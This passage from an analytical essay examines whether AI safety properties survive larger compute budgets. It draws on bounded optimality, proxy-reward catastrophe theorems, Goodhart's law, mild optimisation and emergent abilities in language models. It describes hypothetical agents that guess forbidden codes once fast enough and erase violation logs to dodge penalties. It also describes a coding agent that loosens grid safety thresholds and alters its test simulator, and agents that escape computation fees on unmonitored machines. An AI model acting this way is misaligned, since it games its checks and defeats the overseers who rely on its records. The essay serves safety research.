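The factor is 4 when run lengths double and 4.5 when they triple. When each run is only 10% longer than the last, the factor is 12.1, because the program spends most of its time on earlier runs of similar length. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), 4 is the lowest possible factor for any schedule, and under mild assumptions only doubling schedules achieve it.

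Information about the deadline can reduce the factor. Angelopoulos and Kamali show how a designer with a predicted deadline can scale the doubling runs so that one ends at the predicted time. That run takes half the total time, so the factor is 2 if the prediction is right. If the interruption comes just before then, the run is lost and the factor is 4 again. Ending the run 10% ahead of the predicted time raises the factor to about 2.2 for a correct prediction but protects against small errors. Zilberstein et al., in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, worked out the best sequence of runs for designers who know how likely each deadline is.

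For the universal program, the total speed-up can exceed four. Each program in the sequence may itself need a speed-up to match its rivals, and Russell and Subramanian's proof multiplies the largest of these speed-ups by four. If the worst program in the sequence needs a speed-up of 3, the universal program needs 12.

They also tested the construction on the simulated mail sorter. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program sorted letters faster and more accurately than the best program on the original machine, at every average arrival rate they tried.

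### The same program can act differently

Suppose the deadline is 3 seconds. On M, the universal program has finished only the quick rule by then, so it acts on that rule's answer. On 4M, it finishes the slow rule at 2.75 seconds and acts on that answer. The expected value rises from 0.2 to 0.7, as guaranteed, but the action may change.

In the mail sorter, the quick rule sorts 20% of letters correctly and the slow rule sorts 70% correctly, so at least half of the letters must go to a different bin after the upgrade. The guarantee allows the 30% that the slow rule missorts to include every letter that the quick rule sorted correctly. Even if the quick rule were reliable for hospital mail, the sorter could missort all of it after an upgrade that improved its overall accuracy.

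If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds, the upgrade affects most episodes. In 72.5% of them, the program acts on the slow rule's answer instead of the quick rule's. In another 15%, it has an answer where previously it had none. For any given deadline, the change is abrupt. With a 3-second deadline, the program uses the quick rule's answer when the machine runs at 3.6 times its original speed, but the slow rule's answer at 3.7 times.

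One version of the universal program avoids this change. When no signal marks the deadline, or when each second of computing lowers the value of the answer, the program needs another stopping condition. Russell and Subramanian give it an *aspiration level*, a term Herbert Simon used for a preset standard that is good enough to end deliberation. They set it to the quality that the best program achieves on M. With a known 2-second deadline, that quality is 0.2, so the universal program stops after the quick rule on M and on every faster machine. It gives the same answer on all of them, but sooner on the faster ones. However, on 4M it still scores 0.2, when the slow rule could score 0.7. A designer who raises the aspiration level to get that gain also changes the answer.

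### Different programs can be ABO

With the 2-second deadline, the best value available on M is 0.2. All three rules are ABO on M because each earns at least 0.2 on a machine fast enough to finish running it in time. On M itself, the quick rule always finishes in time and the slow rule never does.

Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter can also send a letter to a reject bin. Suppose a rejected letter is worth 0.3, because a person can sort it later. The best program on M then rejects every letter, since the only sorting rule that finishes in time is worth 0.2. This program never puts a letter in the wrong bin. The middle rule is also ABO, because it is worth 0.5 on a machine 2.5 times as fast, but there it puts half of all letters in the wrong bin. The utility function counts those mistakes, but the correctly sorted letters outweigh them.

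Some properties do not affect value. Merge sort and heapsort both sort a list of n entries by comparing pairs, and both take time proportional to n log n, the lowest growth rate possible for this kind of method. Both are therefore ABO among such methods if value depends only on how soon a correctly sorted list is ready. Suppose a hospital uses one of them to sort a waiting list by urgency. Merge sort, in its usual form, keeps equally urgent patients in order of arrival. Heapsort needs less extra memory but can put a later arrival ahead of an equally urgent earlier one. If fairness to earlier arrivals matters but the utility function omits it, ABO gives no reason to expect it from the next program.

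### Do ABO designs stay the same as machines improve?

Russell and Subramanian speculate that ABO designs are stable across machines that are neither very small nor powerful enough to compute perfect decisions, and across variations in the complexity of the environment.

For tasks where only the time to a correct answer matters, a program that is asymptotically bounded optimal (ABO) at one processor speed is ABO at every speed. A faster processor divides every program's running time by the same number, so a program that takes at most k times as long as any other program on large inputs still does so after the upgrade.

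With deadlines, a program that is ABO on one machine can stop being ABO on a faster one. The quick rule is ABO on M, but it never earns more than 0.2, however fast the machine. On a machine 2.5 times as fast as M, the middle rule earns 0.5, so the quick rule is no longer ABO. The slow rule is ABO at every speed, so whether an ABO design stays ABO in this example depends on which one the designer chose.

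The mail sorter with networks of every running time, and the same penalty of 0.2 a second as before, shows how wide the stable range can be. In this table, the small network is the best at speed 1 and the large network is the best at speed 100. The last two columns give the extra speed-up each of these networks would need to match the best network at the speed in the first column.

| Speed | Best value | Small network | Large network |
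|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.89 | impossible | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.98 | impossible | 1.0 |
| 500 | 0.996 | impossible | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | impossible | impossible |

The small network stops being ABO at a speed of about 3.9, because it sorts only 78% of letters correctly and a faster machine can't improve that. The large network remains ABO at every speed from 1 to 500, with k never above 2.5. A designer who installed it at the start could leave it in place through a 500-fold upgrade, and it would sort each letter the same way throughout. But at speed 1 it scores −0.36, which is worse than a sorter that does nothing.

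A test of the speculation would need a limit on k, set in advance, because a large enough k can make almost any program look stable. With a limit of 10, for example, testers could take a good program for one machine and measure the speed-up it needs to match the best known program on machines 10, 100 and 1,000 times as fast. The speculation would gain support if that speed-up stayed below 10 for many tasks. It would lose support if the speed-up kept growing, or if programs on moderately powerful machines often reached a ceiling like the small network's.

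The language model comparisons in the previous section measured something similar, but the budget was training compute, not machine speed. The LSTM fell further behind the Transformer as compute grew, and if that gap keeps widening, no fixed factor of extra compute will make up for it. With plentiful fresh data, the gap between diffusion and autoregressive models was closer to a constant factor.

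Nobody appears to have proved the speculation for a broad class of tasks or tested it directly. Later work on the universal program has mostly improved its schedule of runs. Russell and Subramanian doubted that the stability would extend to every learning agent. They wrote that if the agent's program is too small, it may have no largely stable best configuration, and the agent would have to keep rewriting itself as it became obsolete.

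## Does a safety property verified at one budget hold at a larger one?

A safety property verified at one budget does not, in general, hold at a larger one. On a small machine, the best program may obey a rule only because breaking it does not yet improve performance. An invented counterexample is enough to prove that the property can fail to carry over.

At the start of each episode, an agent chooses either to do honest work, which earns a reward of 0.6, or to spend the whole episode guessing a secret 20-bit code, which earns 1 if it finds the code and 0 if time runs out first. The safety property is that the agent never tries to guess the code, and this property is not part of the utility function. The budget is the number of guesses the machine can make in an episode. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible codes, so n different guesses succeed with probability n/1,048,576.

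| Guesses per episode | Value of guessing | Value of the best program | How often the best program guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.095 | 0.6 | never |
| 600,000 | 0.572 | 0.6 | never |
| 660,000 | 0.629 | 0.629 | always |
| 1,000,000 | 0.954 | 0.954 | always |

The agent switches at about 629,000 guesses, or 60% of the possible codes. Increasing the number of guesses by 10%, from 600,000 to 660,000, raises the best value by only 0.03, but the agent goes from never breaking the rule to always breaking it.

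A tester who ran this agent at a budget of 100,000 guesses would find no violations, however long the test. A million clean episodes would be good evidence that violations at that budget are rarer than about three in a million, but the tester still could not tell this agent from one that never guesses at any speed.

The example concerns re-optimisation, but the owner could instead move the old program to a faster machine. If its code only does honest work, it keeps doing so. If its code estimates the value of both honest work and guessing and takes the better option, it starts guessing once the machine is fast enough. Asymptotic bounded optimality does not rule this out, because it constrains a program's value, not its behaviour.

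Testing on the small machine misses the problem only because guessing there takes time away from honest work. Suppose honest work left a tenth of the episode free, and finding the code raised the reward from 0.6 to 1. The best program would then guess in its spare time even on the small machine. Its 10,000 guesses would add only 0.004 to its value, but the tester would see a violation in nearly every episode.

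A larger hardware budget can also remove a violation. On a faster computer, the best program for Horvitz's hospital system might ask for the physician's consent if there is time and the reply also improves the decision.

### When the property transfers

Every best program on a machine is safe if the best safe program is worth more than the best unsafe one. For the property to transfer, this has to remain true as the budget grows. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) gives a similar condition for reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it. The agent must get more reward from solving the intended task than it could get in any other way. An agent able to take over the world might break that condition, and a fast enough guesser does break it in the code example.

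One way to meet the condition is to make the forbidden action impossible at any budget. An irrigation controller without a network connection can't send email, however fast its processor. Likewise, a longer proof search never leads Critch's FairBot to cooperate with a defector.

A longer code only raises the switch point, which doubles with each extra bit. With 128 bits, it is about 2 × 10^38 guesses, beyond any foreseeable machine. A lock that allows only three attempts is better, because guessing is worth at most 0.000003 at any speed. Both measures work only if guessing is the only way to get the code. A faster machine might infer the code from other information, such as how long the lock takes to reject each guess.

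Designers can also limit their choice to programs that cannot take the unsafe action. A chess engine that picks its moves from a list of legal ones never plays an illegal move, however deeply it searches. For other agents, a fixed filter can check every action before it takes effect, while the designer re-optimises the rest of the agent. The safety property then holds at a larger budget as long as the filter recognises every form of the violation and the agent can't alter the filter. For example, a filter that blocks guesses at a keypad doesn't stop the agent from persuading a person to type them in.

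Filtering out dishonest programs also lowers performance more as the budget grows. At 100,000 guesses the filter makes no difference, because the best program is already honest. At 1,000,000 it lowers performance by 0.354 per episode, which gives the designer a stronger incentive to remove it.

### How large a penalty is enough?

The remaining option is to include the violation in the utility function. Suppose an agent can gain between 0 and 1 in each episode, and the utility function subtracts L if it commits a violation. Suppose also that some program never commits one and gains g₀ on average. Let G be the best program's average gain before penalties and p its probability of committing a violation in an episode. Its value is G − Lp. This cannot be less than g₀, because the violation-free program is available, and G cannot be more than 1. Therefore

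g₀ ≤ G − Lp ≤ 1 − Lp, which gives p ≤ (1 − g₀)/L

With g₀ = 0.6 and L = 100, the best program commits a violation in at most 0.4% of episodes. The formula does not contain the machine's speed. If a faster machine can imitate the old one, it can still run the violation-free program, so the same limit applies. If the faster machine can run a violation-free program that gains 0.9, the limit falls to 0.1%.

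In the code example, this penalty stops the guessing altogether, because even a certain success would be worth 1 − 100 = −99. Any penalty above 0.4 would be enough, since the code never yields more than 0.4 above what honest work yields.

For other tasks, the limit does not guarantee zero violations. Suppose a faster machine can run a program that always gains 1 but breaks the rule by accident in 0.3% of episodes. Its expected value is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so it replaces the honest program. A tester who found no violations on the old machine would now find about 3,000 in a million episodes. To get fewer than one expected violation per million episodes, the designer would need a penalty above 400,000.

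For a trained program whose value is within ε of the best, the limit becomes (1 − g₀ + ε)/L. An ε of 0.05 raises it from 0.4% to 0.45%. But a developer can't confirm such a small shortfall without measuring rare violations accurately, because overlooking violations in 0.1% of episodes would overstate the program's value by 0.1.

### When the agent can change the record

A real system can penalize only the violations it records. If it records a share d of them, the limit on actual violations rises to (1 − g₀)/(Ld). If it records only one violation in ten, the limit rises from 0.4% to 4%. If it records only one in 250, the limit is 100%, so any violation rate is possible.

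The agent itself may be able to lower d. Suppose a 24-bit password, one of about 16.8 million possibilities, protects the log of violations in the code example, and an agent that finds the password can erase the log. Guessing the password or the reward code is a violation, and the penalty of 100 applies if the log still contains a violation when the episode ends. Honest work is best until the machine can make about 16.7 million guesses per episode, because an agent that might not find the password in time risks the penalty. Above that budget, the best program breaks into the log, erases it and spends any remaining time guessing the reward code.

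Just above this switch point, the agent breaks the rule in every episode, but the log records a violation in only about 0.37% of them, which is within the 0.4% limit. A test at ten million guesses would have found no violations.

The designer therefore has to protect the log from the agent at every budget, for example by keeping it on a device that the agent can't write to or influence. Otherwise the penalty only works until the budget is large enough for the agent to benefit from tampering with the log.

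### Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy on catastrophe

Most designers cannot write down a utility function that includes everything they care about. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses what happens when a very capable agent optimises an imperfect proxy instead. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The recorded results improve while the risk of a severe blackout grows.

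In their model, the designer has a true reward function, which scores each outcome between −1 and 1. The agent sees only a proxy for it, which the designer fixes in advance. Both functions are *consequentialist*, meaning they score outcomes without regard to the actions that led to them. The environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy. The agent knows these probabilities exactly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

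Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best average true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the best average true reward from expertly optimising a reward function that was also chosen without that information. For example, a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

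The model is meant for settings where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. Catastrophe means performance below a threshold between the two. This is worse than if the agent had done nothing useful, but an agent that deliberately minimised the true reward would usually do more damage.

The main theorem gives the minimum information that a proxy must contain about the true reward to avoid catastrophe. Let t be the threshold, and let b be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward behind it. Let a be the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a chosen outcome, for whichever outcome is easiest to attain. The proxy must contain at least this many bits:

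(1/a) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

If the designer supplies less, the agent's average true reward falls below the threshold.

Suppose the outcomes fall into 1,000 groups, only one of which is attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so the outcome the proxy ranks highest in each group must be safe. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, identifying a safe one takes about 10 bits, so doing this for every group takes about 10,000 bits. An agent that can reach the highest-ranked attainable outcome needs this information, while one that acts at random doesn't if most simple behaviour is harmless.

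### How capability enters the model

The other main result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law, is that a limited agent can do better than the contemporary value. They start from a uniform choice among the best uninformed policies and let the agent move away from it in pursuit of proxy reward. A penalty grows as the agent's choice departs from the starting one. The agent ends up choosing each policy with probability proportional to

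(starting probability) × e^(λ × expected proxy reward)

where λ is the optimisation pressure. If the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true reward, then for any positive limit on information, however small, some proxy and some value of λ produce an average true reward above the contemporary value. In the proof, the proxy is a faint copy of the true reward mixed with random noise. A little pressure helps because the policies that score well on it are, on average, slightly better than the rest.

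An invented example with 1,000 plans shows how the benefit can disappear. Of these plans, 500 have a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0.4, and 499 have a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.6. The last plan exploits a flaw and has a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 0.

| Pressure (λ) | Chance of the exploit | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 2.2% | 0.57 |
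| 5 | 23% | 0.46 |
| 7 | 69% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.01 |

The best pressure here is close to 2.5, but finding it requires knowing how many exploits there are and how much reward they yield. The theorem proves only that some improvement, perhaps a tiny one, is possible. This is a weaker result than the paper's general claim that the right limit on capability yields valuable outcomes.

λ also doesn't measure hardware. Both theorems assume the agent already knows the environment completely, so neither gives a machine speed at which catastrophe begins. A developer could limit the change in behaviour by keeping λ fixed as the machine gets faster. No plan's probability could then exceed e^(λR) times its starting probability, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest expected proxy rewards. With λ = 2.5 and R = 2, that factor is about 148. If forbidden plans have a combined starting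 probability of one in a million, the agent chooses one of them at most about 148 times in a million, however fast the machine is.

Jessica Taylor's 2016 *quantilizer* has a simpler limit. It picks at random from the top fraction q of plans, ranked by proxy reward, so no plan's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q. With the 1,000 plans above and q = 1%, it would pick the exploit 10% of the time. The online essay *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* points out that randomising this way also makes an agent less useful.

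### How strong are the assumptions?

A machine with limited speed and memory usually cannot know its whole environment or find the perfect policy. Marklund and colleagues' main theorem therefore describes a limit that bounded-optimal programs may approach as budgets grow, but it doesn't show how close any particular program is to that limit. The theorem also doesn't cover agents with partial knowledge, which could still do serious harm.

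The assumption about the proxy may be harder to defend. The main theorem assumes that each outcome's true reward is independent of the others, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about a similar blackout. An extension allows groups of outcomes to share the same reward, but the groups must still be independent of each other. If a short rule separates good outcomes from bad ones, a designer might need far fewer bits to convey it. The theorem also assumes that what the designer wants is unrelated to what is attainable.

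The bound varies enormously with its inputs. If the threshold is 0.5, b is 0.001 and the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance, the formula gives about four billion bits, which is only half a gigabyte of text. But a designer who supplied that information by choosing between pairs of outcomes would have to make at least four billion choices, because each choice conveys at most one bit.

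Marklund and colleagues give much larger estimates for the coding agent. They estimate that specifying one outcome could take terabytes, since an outcome is a long record of requests, data and logs, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. However, the formula depends on how many bits it takes to identify some safe outcome, not to write out a particular one. If one outcome in a trillion is safe, 40 bits are enough. Terabytes would be needed only if safe outcomes were vastly rarer than that. They could be, because nearly all random records would be nonsense, but simple rules could exclude much of the nonsense, and then the rewards would no longer be independent.

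A designer may also revise the proxy after deployment. Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can usually patch any single failure once they have identified it, though there may be too many possible failures to list in advance. They suggest that agents keep learning the designer's preferences from feedback, by asking questions and by observing the environment. Their theorem does not apply to such agents. They leave open whether it applies to models frozen after training, which may not pursue any single objective in use.

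The theorem is consistent with the penalty bound. The bound assumes that the utility function penalizes every actual violation, whereas the theorem concerns how much information a designer would need in order to give the agent a good enough objective.

### Does testing the proxy help?

There seems to be no direct reply to Marklund and colleagues, but related work examines when proxies fail. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) suppose that developers deploy an agent only if its values agree with human values in nearly every possible state of the world. They prove that if people regard no state as perfect and don't value all states equally, a single wrongly valued state can be enough for catastrophe, in which the agent's favourite state is the one people like least.

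The paper's example is a railway junction with two switches. People value its four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. The agent gives the first three the same values but values the crash at 1.

An invented larger version shows how this could escape notice. Suppose 20 on-off switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, one of which causes a crash. People and the agent both value every other setting at 0.9, but the agent values the crash at 1. The agent starts out equally likely to choose any setting. Optimising with power k multiplies each setting's probability by e^(k × the agent's value for that setting), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. The chance of a crash is about one in a million at k = 0, about 2% at k = 100 and 99.8% at k = 200. Random checks of the agent's values would almost certainly miss the error, and so would a short trial with a weak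 optimiser.

For worlds that vary continuously, Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic proxy passes any test of this kind that requires less than perfect agreement. The proxy can match human values almost everywhere but have a narrow spike at the worst state. They stress that their proof shows only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. People who regard many states as perfect are also safer, because a catastrophic proxy must then score all of those states wrongly as well as score a terrible one too highly.

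A proxy that is close to the true utility in every outcome gives a much better guarantee than one that is close only on average. A comment on the online post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* argues that proxies fail when an agent reaches situations where they are not even approximately right. If the proxy is always within ε of the true utility, the outcome with the highest proxy score has a true utility within 2ε of the best possible, at any budget. Combined with the penalty bound, this limits violations to (1 − g₀ + 2ε)/L, or 0.6% with ε = 0.1 and the earlier figures. But if the agent can erase a violation that should carry a penalty of 100, the proxy is wrong by 100 in that outcome, and the guarantee is worthless.

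The distribution of a proxy's errors also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which too much optimisation becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on how common extreme errors in the proxy are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that it also depends on how the errors relate to the true goal. In one of its cases, large errors tend to occur where the goal is poorly met, and optimisation drives the goal towards zero. This decline is faster when extreme errors are rarer, so a proxy with rarer extreme errors is not always safer.

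Optimising a proxy can even help, as Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Suppose happiness x and beauty y are equally valuable, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if the agent began with 3 units of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it began with 2 of each. Because beauty cannot fall below zero, the loss is limited however much computing the agent has. Neth challenges an older theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which predicts harm if neglected features can fall far enough. The same point suggests a practical safeguard, which is to limit how much damage the agent can do to anything its proxy leaves out.

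### Does costly computation make agents milder?

An agent that has to pay for its own thinking may settle for a good plan before it finds an extreme one. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, an online essay, illustrates this with a machine that prints tickets worth a random amount between 0 and 1. The player pays c for each ticket and can cash in only the best. If the best so far is worth x, another ticket raises it by (1 − x)²/2 on average. The player should therefore stop as soon as

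x ≥ 1 − √(2c)

An agent choosing among plans faces the same problem if examining each plan lowers its utility by c. It still maximises its total utility, including these losses, but it does so by accepting the first plan that is good enough.

Suppose the top 0.1% of plans are exploits that break a safety rule. As thinking takes fewer resources, the agent becomes more selective, so exploits make up a larger share of the plans it would accept.

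| Cost of examining a plan | Lowest value the agent accepts | Average number of plans examined | Chance of choosing an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.0000005 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 100% |

The agent's mildness disappears gradually as its hardware gets faster. If the agent is penalized for the time it spends searching, a machine ten times as fast makes an exploit about three times as likely, until only exploits meet the standard. Designers can slow this by penalizing each operation by a fixed amount, regardless of the hardware's speed. But a more efficient search would still examine each plan in fewer operations, and an agent that could search for exploits directly would not have to find one by chance.

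Penalising every operation does not always favour safe behaviour either. It favours plans that are simple to find and carry out, and the simplest plan may skip a safety check. In other cases, a high penalty might lead the agent to stop altogether. The essay describes an agent that solves a set of puzzles and shuts itself down once the penalty for further checking exceeds the likely gain.

Agents may also avoid the fee, for example by running their computations on a machine that the designer doesn't monitor. The essay suggests that even a badly designed fee might partly prevent this, because an agent that accepts the first adequate plan is less likely to find the loophole. But one escape is enough to end the protection. With a 1% chance of escape at each step, the agent has a 63% chance of escaping within 100 steps and a 99% chance within 500. Even a partial escape lowers the effective fee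 on computation, which leads the agent to search harder and makes further escapes more likely. The essay warns that, because of this feedback, a slight change to the fee could cause a sudden shift from mild behaviour to full maximisation.

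## Are the capability jumps of scaled AI systems changes of this kind?

Some capability jumps, meaning sharp rises in measured performance between neighbouring scales or successive models, are changes of this kind. In small networks, researchers have seen one way of solving a task replace another as the data, model size or length of training changed. For large commercial models, nobody appears to have separated a change of strategy from the other causes of a capability jump.

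Suppose a model scores 5% on an arithmetic test and its larger successor scores 80%. Any of the causes in this table could explain the difference, and several may act together.

| Cause | How it produces a jump | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Switch of strategy | The model solves the task by a different method | Examine the network's internal workings, or its errors on unusual inputs |
| All-or-nothing scoring | Near misses earn nothing | Rescore the same answers with partial credit |
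| Many required steps | Small gains in reliability multiply | Measure the reliability of single steps |
| Variation between training runs | Some runs learn the task and others don't | Train several models of each size |
| Changed method or test harness | The newer model has different training, tools or memory | Test both models under the same conditions |

A switch of strategy need not make the score jump, because without a hard deadline the old and new programs score the same at the hardware budget where one overtakes the other. But this applies only to the score used to choose the program. Developers train language models to predict text in general, and arithmetic is a tiny part of that text. A new way of adding numbers could therefore raise an arithmetic score by 75 points while barely changing the average prediction error.

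### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and gives dozens of examples. On a test of short sums and products, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, while the 13-billion-parameter version, which took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, scored higher. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

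Another example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model failed it, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, a later model of broadly the same design, passed after training with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

Wei and colleagues also reported that the better way to use a model can change with scale. On maths problems, asking Google's LaMDA models to write out intermediate steps beat asking for the answer directly only from about 10^23 FLOP upwards. The researchers tested both methods at each scale, so they measured this switch point directly, though these may not be the best two methods.

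The models in such comparisons usually differ greatly in size. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites a benchmark on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, a model with 13 billion scored 8%, and a model with 175 billion scored 80%. Going from 13 billion to 175 billion takes about 27 successive 10% increases in parameter count. Each increase may have added less than three percentage points to the score, so these figures do not establish a discontinuity in the sense used earlier.

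In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blamed most of the jumps on scoring. Suppose a model must get every digit of a sum right to earn a point. If its errors are independent, then

chance of a correct answer ≈ (chance of a correct token)^(number of tokens)

and the score can stay near zero for a long time while each token steadily becomes more reliable. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic questions by counting wrong digits, and the jump became a smooth improvement. They also asked more questions, which revealed that even the small models sometimes gave a fully correct answer.

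More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model rates the right option as most likely. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers by the probability it gave to the right option, its jumps disappeared too. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing harsh scoring rules.

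Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this argument. They found that prediction error on six emergent tasks was already improving in models that still scored no better than chance. But they did not think exact matching could fully explain the jumps, because some occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. In 2024 Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists also thought the new scoring did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it as contested whether these abilities appear suddenly.

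Rescoring cannot show whether a model changed strategy, because it measures how good the answers are, and a new method can replace an old one without any jump in quality. An all-or-nothing score may also be the right one for the user, since a door code with three of its four digits correct does not open the door.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

Small differences in per-step reliability can produce large differences in success on long tasks. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, then an n-step task succeeds with probability p^n.

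| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing 32 steps | Longest task completed at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 3.4% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 19.4% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 72.5% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 96.8% | 692 steps |

An agent that improves from 90% to 99% per step goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding without changing its method.

This calculation also limits how abrupt such a rise can be. For any task with many steps, the error rate per step must fall by about three-quarters or more to raise the success rate by 50 percentage points. If doubling the budget halves the error rate, a 10% larger budget adds at most about 3.5 points to the success rate, whether the task has 50 steps or 5,000. Adding steps only shifts the rise to a larger budget. So if a 10% increase in compute raised success by 50 points, the number of steps would be unlikely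 to explain it unless each step had suddenly become much more reliable.

The scores of 1%, 8% and 80% can be checked in this way if we assume that the benchmark requires every step to be right, and that the negative logarithm of each step's reliability, which is close to its error rate when errors are rare, follows a power law in model size. The two smaller models' scores then predict 72% for the largest, not far from its actual 80%. But the prediction is sensitive to the smallest model's score. It falls to 56% if that model's true score was 2%, and rises to 81% if it was 0.5%. An ordinary test of a few hundred questions can't reliably distinguish such low scores, which is why Schaeffer and colleagues' larger tests mattered.

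Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured the effect with a task that requires no planning. At each turn the model looks up a word in a list and adds the number beside it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant reliability of 99% per turn, that chance would have been 86%.

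The steps were therefore not equally reliable. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later turns. This effect can't lower a score that counts only flawless runs, because it begins after the first mistake. But even with a correct record, the models were less reliable at turn 100 than at the start, which does lower such a score.

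Models trained to reason before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. DeepSeek's V3 model failed at four steps when it had to answer immediately, while R1, its reasoning version, could carry out more than 100. This jump does involve a change of method, because DeepSeek trained R1 to work through the problem in writing.

### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

A number called the seed determines a network's random initial parameter values and the random order of its training data. Most comparisons between scales use one trained model of each size, so a lucky or unlucky seed can look like an effect of scale.

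Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small Transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, separating the runs that had learned to handle longer numbers from those that hadn't. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from the low cluster to the high one, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

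Suppose successful training runs score 95% and failed ones score 5%, and a larger network raises the share of successful runs from 45% to 55%. The average score rises from 45.5% to 54.5%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 95%. A developer who trains one network of each size has about a 30% chance of seeing a 90-point rise and about a 20% chance of seeing a 90-point fall.

Scoring rules do not explain the clusters. Zhao and colleagues also found them with continuous measures of error, sometimes where none were visible in accuracy. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, likewise concludes that continuous scoring smooths some jumps but two clusters of runs remain.

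The same pattern appeared in language models. Training many large models from scratch would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models and trained them further, using 80 seeds. A tenth of the training data came from MMLU. Some of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around 25% or higher. This experiment tests whether a model relearns a format, which is a much smaller change than acquiring a new ability.

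One change in the addition experiment was abrupt even across many seeds. No single-layer network could handle longer numbers, however wide it was, and successful runs first appeared at three layers. Zhao and colleagues call this the minimum capacity for the task. The change resembles an enlargement of the feasible set, since a deeper network can run programs that a shallower one can't. Wei and colleagues had similarly suggested that a problem requiring many sequential steps might need at least a proportional number of layers. But most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a jump can appear well above the size at which the program first fits.

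In another experiment, networks learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. Every training example fitted both a rule based on sentence structure and a simpler rule based on word order. On new sentences that distinguished the rules, networks with three layers scored about 70%, which means they applied neither consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% by following sentence structure, but some scored 0% by following word order. Both rules worked equally well in training, so, as with tied bounded-optimal programs, the developer could not predict from the training score alone which behaviour they would get.

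### New mechanisms inside a network

The clearest evidence that a jump has a mechanism comes from changing a network's internal state. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. Pythia's developers saved copies of the models throughout training. In one task, the prompt lists the digits 1 to 9 and then starts again, and the model must continue the repetition.

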